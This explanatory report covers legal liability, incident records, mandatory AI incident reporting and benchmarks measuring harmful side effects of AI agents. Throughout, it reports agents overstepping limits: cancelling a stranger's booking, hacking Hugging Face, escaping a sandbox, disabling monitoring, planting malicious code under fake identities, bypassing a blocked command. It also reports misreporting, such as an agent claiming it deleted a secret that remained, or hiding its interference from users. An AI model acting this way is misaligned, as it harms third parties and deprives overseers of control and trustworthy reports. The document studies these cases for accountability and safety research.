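Economists often favour placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Haykel and Herbosch both think this will often be the developer, which controls training and safeguards. Herbosch makes an exception for users who understand the risk, such as a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. Courts could also consider who controlled the agent's access, who knew of the danger, or who profits. In the gym case, these criteria point to different parties.

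| Criterion | Who it points to in the gym case |
| --- | --- |
| Cheapest prevention | The booking company, which needed one more check on its server |
| Control of access | Bird, who connected the agent, and the booking company, whose server accepted the command |
| Knowledge of the risk | Anthropic, which had reported more risky behaviour in its own tests |
| Profit | Anthropic and the booking company, though Bird gained a place in the queue |

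Which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost depends on how many cases the court considers. The booking company could have prevented this harm at the lowest cost, but Anthropic could reduce similar harms on thousands of websites at once. Knowledge is a fairer basis for blame, though using it can discourage testing. Profit is a poor basis for blame, because the volunteers behind a free harness would owe nothing however careless they were. It makes more sense for assigning a loss that nobody carelessly caused.

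Mukherjee and Chang combine some of these ideas. They would judge the developer by how the system behaved at release, and the user by what the user did with a system of that kind. This works best if the developer has published its test results, because the user can't respond to risks that only the developer knows about.

### When everyone took precautions

Comparative fault can't divide a loss if nobody was at fault. This is the problem in IMDA's case of Alice, whose agent hacked a cloud company to sign her up for a class. The paper came out of discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They went through the parties asking what each controlled and what it could reasonably have done:

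- The model developer could train the model to follow instructions and disclose how often it fails to ask for permission.
- The provider of the browser tool could perhaps block sites known to be harmful, but its tool had worked as designed.
- The company that sold the assistant could test it and give users a way to approve its actions.
- Alice could tell the agent to ask first, which she had done, and watch it work.
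- The cloud company had industry-standard security. It might also have needed defences aimed specifically at agents, such as a CAPTCHA.

The group suggested holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". It doubted that she should have to monitor the agent constantly, since agents may act unexpectedly at any point. A better prompt probably wouldn't have helped, since the agent overrode the one she gave.

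Members disagreed about what should happen if every party had been careful. Some thought that anyone who builds or uses agents knows they behave unpredictably and so accepts the risk. Others worried that this would create unlimited liability. One proposal was to make a single party pay the victims first and then recover contributions from the rest. The paper also mentions capping liability, applying it only to consumer products, or limiting it to people within one or two steps of the agent's act. It doesn't choose among these options.

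The company that sold the assistant looks like the best candidate to pay first. It chose to offer an agent with broad access, it can spread the cost across its customers, and the victims can find it more easily than they can find Alice.

### Contracts and insurance

Companies usually decide in advance who will bear a loss. One way is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's liability. Suppose the operator in the freezer case had promised to indemnify the developer. If all parties were solvent and only severally liable, the tenant would still collect $300,000 from the developer. The developer would then recover that amount from the operator, which would end up paying $700,000 in total. If the operator were insolvent, the developer would recover little from it.

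That contract can't take away the tenant's claim, because the tenant isn't a party to it. The seller of Alice's assistant had terms making users responsible for everything the assistant did. Those terms might help the seller recover money from Alice, subject to consumer law, but they don't stop the cloud company from suing the seller. IMDA's group feared that each business would pass the risk to the next until it reached the consumer, who has the least power to negotiate.

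In discrimination cases over certain automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. They cannot shift this liability by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* adds that the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. A similar rule for agents would have to define intended use, which is hard to do for a general-purpose assistant.

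Insurance matters most when a party can't pay. If the insolvent operator had a liability policy that paid out $250,000, the tenant's recovery under several liability would rise from $400,000 to $650,000. The tenant's own property insurer might instead pay for the fish and then sue the careless parties in the tenant's place. Yao notes that HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Yao also suggests lower premiums for agents that ask before high-risk acts. But policies have limits and exclusions, and a party still owes whatever its policy doesn't cover.

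### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and they may also retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't take back a copy if someone misuses it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can cut off the customer. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud company's servers and harms another company.

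A business that runs the model itself should usually bear more of the loss than one that uses a hosted model, because it controls more of the system. If it removed the safeguards, most of the fault is probably its own. But the developer still chose how to train the model and whether to warn people about behaviour it had seen in tests. The cloud company has a weaker connection to the harm if it only rented out computers and had no reason to suspect a problem.

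Open models also make it more likely that a responsible party can't pay or can't be found. A private person may be running the agent, and the developer may be a group of volunteers or a company abroad. Under several liability, the victim would bear those parties' shares of the loss, while joint and several liability could shift them to a cloud company that was only slightly careless.

### Blaming the nearest human

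Companies often have a person approve what an automated system does. If something goes wrong, that person is easy to identify and blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient shouldn't take. The hospital blames the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake.

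An experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, suggests that people don't readily shift blame to a system's developer when the system restricts their choices. Participants supervised an AI system that let them choose from six, four, two or only one response. They held the AI and its developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six.

Courts can guard against this by asking what the supervisor could have done. An employee who has to approve 400 agent requests an hour has nine seconds for each. If the employee misses a harmful command, they may have made a mistake, but most of the fault lies with whoever set that pace. McGee's case is different because he was driving and chose to look for his phone. Even so, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility.

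## Recording the incident

A jury hears evidence before it divides responsibility, but most incidents never reach a jury. Much earlier, somebody writes a record of the incident for a public database, a regulator or a company's own files, and the wording of that record influences who tries to prevent the next incident.

### One event, several labels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. According to the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, the system was "used and misused", which harmed a community. An AI model wrote this explanation, and the OECD warns that it isn't an official view. The explanation is also inconsistent with the summary above it, which describes the agent as acting "autonomously", and it describes the harm as indirect in one sentence and direct in the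 next.

ASD described the same event as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. It linked it to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. Axios called it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that it was a "textbook alignment failure", but thought the real risk was fragile infrastructure like the gym's booking system.

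| Label | Who should act | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Users, by asking for different things | The agent chose the cancellation. |
| Misalignment | The developer, by changing how it trains the model | The server would have accepted the command from anyone. |
| Security flaw | The booking company, by adding a check | The agent used the flaw on a real person. |
| Autonomous hack | Police and cyber security agencies | Possibly no human intended it. |

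"Misuse" fits worst, since Bird probably neither ordered nor permitted the cancellation. "Misalignment" fits better, but ASD's advice doesn't follow from it. The agency advised individuals to approve their agents' actions and advised online services to fix their vulnerabilities, but it gave no advice specifically to the companies that train models. That may reflect whom an Australian agency can influence.

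A database that accepts only one label per event will produce misleading statistics. A researcher counting misalignment cases would include this one if they relied on ASD but might omit it if they relied on the OECD's monitor.

### Finding causes without assigning blame

Aviation has long kept accident investigation separate from deciding who is to blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators don't apportion blame or liability, and courts deal with liability instead.

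The two kinds of finding can differ even on the same facts. A liability finding requires a legal ground for making a particular defendant pay. A preventive finding ends in a recommendation to whoever can make a useful change, even if they did nothing wrong. In the gym case, a court would have little reason to discuss why the agent couldn't put the stranger back, but an accident investigator could recommend that booking systems hold a cancelled place for a few minutes so people can undo mistakes.

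Investigators also try to find more than one cause. In 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had told the passenger jet to descend while its onboard warning system was telling the crew to climb. The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of his own warning system. The rules were also unclear about which instruction crews should follow. The investigators reported these wider problems along with the immediate errors, and a Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic company.

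The gym case also has several causes. Andrew Kay, of the security company Illumio, told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy was the accelerant and the broken authorisation was the vulnerability. If the record names only the missing authorisation check as the "root cause", the booking company will add one, but the agent may find a different flaw in the next system it uses. A malicious member could still cancel strangers' reservations if the record names only the model's training.

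METR uses the term "root cause" more narrowly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that. The investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also retrain models with parts of the data removed. Such an investigation could explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why responders let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, which is a question about people and procedures.

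METR documented 44 incidents at the main AI companies in a report published in May. Comparing that many cases is much easier if the records all have the same fields.

### What a useful record contains

This is how the gym case would look in such a record. Every entry depends partly on Bird's account and the messages he gave the ABC, so "high" applies only if those are genuine.

| Field | Entry | Confidence |
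| --- | --- | --- |
| System | OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6 | Medium. Several accounts name the model, but Steinberger noted that the precise one wasn't specified. |
| Task wording | Book a class. Later, move Bird up the waitlist. | High for the tasks, low for the exact words |
| Access granted | Bird's gym account, apparently with no approval step | Medium. Nobody has published his settings. |
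| Route | The agent sent commands to the booking API, got round the booking window, and cancelled the first person's place as a test. | High for the acts, low for whether Bird had asked about the waitlist by then |
| Limits crossed | The gym's booking window, and another member's control of their own place. No known instruction from Bird forbade either act. | Medium |
| What the agent's records show it recognised | The place belonged to someone else, and the server didn't check who was cancelling. | High. No published reasoning shows whether it thought the cancellation was acceptable. |
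| Safeguards present | Identity checks on bookings and on joining the waitlist | High |
| Safeguards absent | An identity check on cancellations, and an approval step | High for the check, medium for the approval step |
| Earlier warnings | Anthropic had reported risky behaviour in computer tasks, and the press had reported problems with OpenClaw. | High that the warnings existed, low on who had read them |
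| Harm | One member lost first place on a waitlist. | Medium. The member hasn't spoken publicly. |
| Reversibility | The agent couldn't restore the place. The gym or the software company probably could. | High for the agent, medium for the companies |

A single confidence rating for the whole record would be misleading. The claim that a check was missing is well supported, since the agent's messages describe the flaw and Aikido showed that such a flaw could produce this behaviour. The order of events is much less certain, though it matters more for deciding what Bird had asked for.

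The entry on earlier warnings should specify what people were warned about. In February 2026, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quoted one expert who said the tool combined access to private data, external communication and exposure to untrusted content, and another who worried about prompt injection. Steinberger replied that the software was "simply not done yet". These warnings are mostly about outsiders stealing a user's data and barely cover an agent harming a stranger for its user's benefit. If the record said only that "the risks were known", a reader could easily think Bird had ignored a warning about this problem.

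The record should quote what the agent wrote instead of describing what it "knew" or "wanted". A separate entry should state whether the operator ordered, permitted or forbade the act, with the date of that judgement and the name of whoever made it. Anthropic changed its view of its own incidents between July and September, and a reader should be able to see such a revision while the original facts stay the same.

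### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced draft guidance on this duty, lists early risk detection and accountability among its aims. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and emergency medical triage, and some that are part of regulated products.

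Latham & Watkins, a law firm, explains that an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" results in outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters when a person acts between the AI's mistake and the harm. Suppose a triage system wrongly ranks a patient as low priority, a doctor accepts the ranking, and the patient dies. The provider might argue in court that the doctor's decision was a superseding cause, but it would still have to report the death.

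A provider doesn't have to prove causation before reporting an incident. Under the EU's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" is enough. This is a lower standard than a claimant has to meet, which makes sense because a report is meant to start an inquiry. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a provider can file an incomplete report and finish it later. But under the draft guidance, a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale, and the seriousness of property damage depends on factors such as its economic impact and permanence.

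The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should follow the same dates. Older summaries give the earlier starting date of 2 August 2026.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

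- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

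| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
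| Imminent danger to life | Shorter deadlines for deaths and some other incidents | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Starting date | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms |

New York's wording suits agents better. In California, a developer still debating whether its model "deceived" anyone could argue that it hasn't yet discovered a critical safety incident. In New York, the deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion.

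The New York statute also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might argue that the agent's own behaviour was the "factor". The clause only means that this statute doesn't prevent such an argument, so it wouldn't create a defence that other laws rule out.

### Whether anyone had to report the Hugging Face attack

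Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws arguably didn't require it. Nobody had been physically hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only reporting category that could still apply was the one for deception.

For an incident to fall in that category, a model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have been deceptive, or might just have used every available means to solve the task. They thought OpenAI's test probably didn't fall under the exclusion for evaluations, because it was designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target rather than an attack on a real company. They found increased catastrophic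 risk the hardest condition to establish, since the incident fell far short of causing mass casualties.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion more broadly, to cover the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports the narrower reading because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception.

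Both pieces appeared in July, before METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in its dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. This finding makes deception easier to argue, though an interest in tampering is weaker evidence than successful tampering. The requirement of catastrophic risk is still a serious obstacle. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents suggests that a worse one is possible, but it is unclear how much a single incident has to show.

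The argument also concerns only state law. Freshfields points out that Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Whether this duty covered the Hugging Face attack would depend on how seriously the attack damaged property and whether the duty extends to tests of unreleased models.

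OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, one day after linking the attack to its own agents. The weakness in the law matters more for incidents that no outside victim has noticed. KQED points out that nobody in government can say how often models in development have gone out of control at companies that did not disclose it.

Even a compulsory report could have been nearly useless, because California and New York require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could comply without disclosing the task's wording, what the agent could access or any earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to ask about such details, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long detection took. They also want reporting to depend on whether an event reveals something new about a risk, so that a company doesn't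 have to prove deception before it files. For less urgent events, a company could send a brief notice first and a full report later.

### Candid records in court

A record good enough to prevent another incident is also good evidence for a claimant. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including internal reviews of the Hugging Face attack, earlier cases of unauthorised access by its agents, and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards. They warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to spoliation sanctions, which courts impose on parties that lose or destroy evidence.

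Unlike a preservation request, a subpoena requires a company to hand over records unless the company successfully challenges it. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Delaware has also served one, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

California's lawsuit shows how a company's disclosures can help its opponents. The Associated Press reports that the state cites OpenAI's October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

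Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are allegations, but they suggest that a company can't avoid litigation just by publishing less.

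A company can't safely destroy records once it expects a lawsuit, but it can choose not to write a frank analysis. This problem has already arisen with data breaches. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a breach, although the bank had commissioned it through lawyers. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers handling breaches often discouraged investigators from making recommendations or writing full reports. The rule against using later repairs to prove negligence gives companies limited reassurance, because many American courts don't extend it to the report that recommended the repairs.

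California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy. New York's office must also consider sending reports to the state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones. American aviation law protects reports more strongly by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident from lawsuits for damages, though claimants can still use the underlying facts. English law gives less protection, and in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) the Court of Appeal allowed a claimant to rely on an official air accident report.

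The American approach would be a sensible starting point for AI incidents. Claimants would have the transcripts, access settings and earlier warnings, and companies could discuss what to change without giving claimants an argument. But an independent board writes the aviation reports, whereas an AI company usually investigates itself and could label damaging facts "analysis". A legislature could address this by protecting the analysis only if the company preserves the complete transcripts and files the factual entries with a regulator.

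## Classifying side effects in evaluations

An incident record describes a single event. In an evaluation, researchers give an agent the same task many times under controlled conditions, so they can count how often it takes a harmful route and compare one model with another. Most evaluations measure only whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that got Bird into his class by removing a stranger from the list would pass.

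### Passing by a harmful route

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, call this "harmful success" and measure it with 150 coding tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the text of one file to another, without adding it again if the script is run twice. The agent meets that condition by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to touch. One short program then checks whether the merged file is correct, and another checks for this particular harm.

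Four leading agents completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37.0 per cent without causing harm. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest completion rate (98.7 per cent) and the lowest rate of safe completion (26.7 per cent), so choosing a model by task success alone would have selected the one that completed the fewest tasks safely.

These figures don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. Chen and colleagues had AI models reword ordinary tasks until weaker agents completed them but caused harm, collected 1,046 such cases, and kept the 150 that AI judges rated highest. On the other hand, each task has a test for only one harm, and that test checks only the final state, so it would miss a file permission that the agent widened and later restored.

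*ExploitGym* deals with the narrower problem of whether the agent got the right answer by the wrong method. After an agent captures a flag, an AI judge reads the transcript and the attack code and decides whether the agent used the specified vulnerability. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as using the specified vulnerability. The share was 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 36 per cent (4 of 11) for GLM-5.1. In the transcripts that *ExploitGym* reviewed by hand, agents had usually come across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. More rarely, an agent decided that its assigned vulnerability was hopeless and looked for another.

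The published success count still doesn't separate two very different kinds of failure. GPT-5.5's 778 failures include 90 tasks in which it captured the flag by a disallowed method and 688 in which it never captured the flag. The judge also checks only how the agent got the flag, so an agent that used the right vulnerability but attacked another company along the way could still be counted as a success.

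### Early side-effect measures

Research on side effects began with much simpler agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues described a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase standing in its path. Its designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone, so one of their proposals was to penalise change in general:

score = task reward − weight × change from a baseline

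The baseline is the state of the world that the evaluator uses for comparison. It could be the state before the agent started or the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for booking a gym class and loses 4 for each of the other members whose bookings differ from the baseline. While the agent is working, two members cancel their own bookings.

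| What the agent does | Score against the starting state | Score against doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books an open place | 10 − 4 × 2 = 2 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Books an open place and blocks the two members' cancellations | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 4 × 2 = 2 |
| Cancels a stranger's booking and takes the place | 10 − 4 × 3 = −2 | 10 − 4 × 1 = 6 |

If an evaluation measures side effects against the starting state, the agent scores best by stopping two people from changing their own plans. Measuring against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this but creates another problem. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the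 vase back on the belt. They suggested comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as a change.

Krakovna and colleagues also proposed a better measure of change, called relative reachability. It looks at how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states:

change = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

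R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s immediately and 0 if it can't get there at all. Bird's agent could not put the stranger back on the list, so every state with the stranger in first place became unreachable, and the penalty would be large. If the agent could have reversed the cancellation in one step, the penalty would have been small.

These measures worked in small simulated worlds where researchers could list every state, which nobody can do for the internet. The measures also don't account for permission, so the penalty for deleting a stranger's file is no higher than for deleting one the operator was happy to lose. Finally, the weight has to be set correctly. In the last row of the table, cancelling a stranger's booking still scores 6 against inaction, while giving up scores 0. If the class is full, the weight must be above 10 for giving up to score higher than the cancellation.

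### Comparing acts with permissions

Newer benchmarks mostly compare what the agent did with what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of authorised changes, and a program flags any other change except marking an email as read after dealing with it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to a linked support ticket, which the program flagged.

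Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. The paper emphasises that 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorised change, but this figure exaggerates how often agents meet the goal while causing harm. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous and the agent is supposed to ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts every run as meeting the goal. They account for 192 of the 252 runs included in the 12.8 per cent. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure is 4.1 per cent.

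The measured rate depends on where the evaluator sets the boundary of permission, much as the older measures depended on the baseline. If the evaluator does not count extra changes to items the agent was already allowed to alter, the overall rate drops from 15.2 to 13.3 per cent. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, it drops to 7.6 per cent. The models keep roughly the same ranking under all of these rules, so comparisons between models depend less on the choice of rule than the rates do.

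### Coding each side effect

A count of unauthorised acts mixes stray comments with stolen credentials. An evaluator can separate them by answering the same questions about each side effect:

1. Did the operator order it, permit it, forbid it or not address it, or did the agent act on the wrong target?
2. Was it a means to the goal or a by-product?
3. Do the agent's records show that it recognised the limit?
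4. How severe was it, and how easily could someone undo it?
5. Would a competent human with the same task and access have foreseen it?

An effect of the agent's act is a means if the agent's plan would have failed without it, and otherwise a by-product. If the stranger had stayed in first place, Bird wouldn't have moved up, so the removal was a means. If an agent sends so many requests that the booking site slows down for everybody else, the slowdown is a by-product, because the agent would have got the booking without it.

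Whether a harm counts as a side effect can depend on how the coder describes it. If an agent deletes somebody's download to free disk space, it needs the space but gains nothing from the owner's loss, so a coder could call the loss a by-product. It's safer to code the change itself, here the file's deletion, and leave the owner's loss to the question about severity.

Whether a harm is a by-product of the agent's plan or a means to its goal affects the choice of remedy. An agent can usually avoid a by-product and still finish its task, but to avoid a harmful means it must change its plan or give up. Instructions to be careful will therefore probably work less well against harmful means than against by-products.

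*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use harmful means to complete a task, with 268 cases in which something the agent needs is already in use. In one, a user wants a room for a client meeting of eight people, but a regular team meeting has the only suitable room. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled the team meeting, booked the room, and told the user only that the client meeting was booked. Across 17 models and three harnesses, agents completed their own task and caused the existing one to fail in 44.5 per cent of runs. Adding a sentence that asked agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced this to 38.2 per cent. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so these are not rates for everyday use.

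The same experiment shows why recognition should be coded separately. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs and deliberately interfered in 68.5 per cent of those, compared with 36.1 per cent of the rest. This rules out ignorance as the main explanation. It doesn't prove that noticing a conflict makes an agent more likely to interfere, because an agent often has to find out what is holding a resource before it can take it. If the records show no sign of recognition, the coder should write exactly that, since an agent can recognise a limit without writing it down.

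Recording what the agent told the user is also useful. In 31.9 per cent of audited runs where an agent deliberately displaced existing work and finished its own task, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor its interference.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, and invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One case brings most of the questions together. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to somebody else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and did so after the researcher approved. Ash's owner had to set up the email again by hand. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but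 the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

The owner's instructions did not address the reset, and the researcher had no authority to approve it. Ash used the reset as a means to complete its task, and its own word for the step shows that it recognised how drastic it was. The owner could reverse the reset only with some effort. Almost any competent human would have foreseen that the owner would lose access to email. Ash also failed at its task, so a benchmark that counts only harmful successes would leave this case out.

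Another agent in the study refused to give a researcher a Social Security number from an email, but then forwarded the full email with the number in it. That disclosure was a by-product, since the agent could have removed the number and still sent the rest. It was also more serious than the reset, because nobody can undo it. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen.

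The question of whether a competent human would have foreseen the harm is the easiest to answer unfairly, because almost any accident looks obvious afterwards. Before people see any results, an evaluator should give them the task and a description of the agent's access, and ask them to list what might go wrong. The evaluator can then report how many of them named the kind of harm that occurred.

### What a combined score conceals

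Suppose two agents each attempt the same booking task 100 times. No run has more than one unauthorised side effect, and each agent's combined score is the number of completed runs minus the number of runs with a side effect.

| Number of runs | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the task | 90 | 90 |
| Had an unauthorised side effect | 20 | 20 |
| **Combined score** | **70** | **70** |
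| Operator had forbidden it | 2 | 12 |
| Instructions did not address it | 18 | 8 |
| It was a means | 4 | 18 |
| It was a by-product | 16 | 2 |
| Records show the agent recognised the limit | 3 | 15 |
| Severe | 1 | 5 |
| Nobody could undo it | 2 | 9 |
| A competent human would have foreseen it | 19 | 12 |

Agent A is clumsy. It might email a booking confirmation to the whole class, and clearer instructions could prevent many such mistakes. Agent B knowingly breaks rules to get the booking. Its instructions are already clear, so its operator needs to restrict what it can access.

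Even the separate rates don't show which features occurred together. At least 7 of Agent B's 20 side effects must have been both forbidden and recognised (12 + 15 − 20), and as many as 12 could have been. The number that were forbidden, recognised and impossible to undo could be anything from 0 to 9. An evaluator can show the overlap by publishing the codes for every run.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found a similar pattern in real models. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had an AI play the user and supply the tool results from there. Three models had similar average scores for overeagerness on a scale from 1 to 10, with Kimi K3 at 1.53, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.50 and GPT-5.6 Terra at 1.38. But each had a different main weakness. When the user only asked questions, Kimi K3 changed files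 in 31 runs out of 100, about twice as often as DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, and Terra was the most likely to remove a file's write protection.

Lim and Neo note that developers have reported this kind of behaviour in their own models. Anthropic described Mythos 5 getting round a block on the command "git" by giving the command another name. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to another machine to restart a job that the user had only asked it to keep running. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, reported "excessive proactiveness". Anthropic and OpenAI found their examples by monitoring internal use, which outsiders can't repeat.

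Scoring a model without regard to its harness can also mislead. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the harness. The rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

### Attempts and near misses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to classify side effects after one of its own evaluations went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations.

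In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and messaged the project's maintainers. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code.

AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. This count exaggerates the difference between the models, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. A fairer comparison is the share of runs with at least one such action, which was 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 (21 per cent) and 1 of 35 for Sol (3 per cent). Even the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

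The severity code needs two entries here, one for what happened and one for what would have happened if the maintainer had accepted the agent's code. AISI found no harm from the attempt, but it could have compromised everyone who installed the project. If only actual damage counted, an agent would get a better score when its victim was alert enough to stop it.

Recognition is harder to code. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people. The cover-up suggests that the agent expected objections, but it might have done the same if it thought it was attacking a simulated company, so the right entry is "can't tell".

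### Common errors

Impossible tasks are one source of error. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. If every successful route is harmful, the evaluation measures whether the agent will give up, which is useful to know but doesn't show which route it prefers. Qu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking that an agent can finish each task without doing harm. They also check that a scripted cautious agent does less harm than a scripted reckless one. But in some of AISI's runs, agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks don't explain everything.

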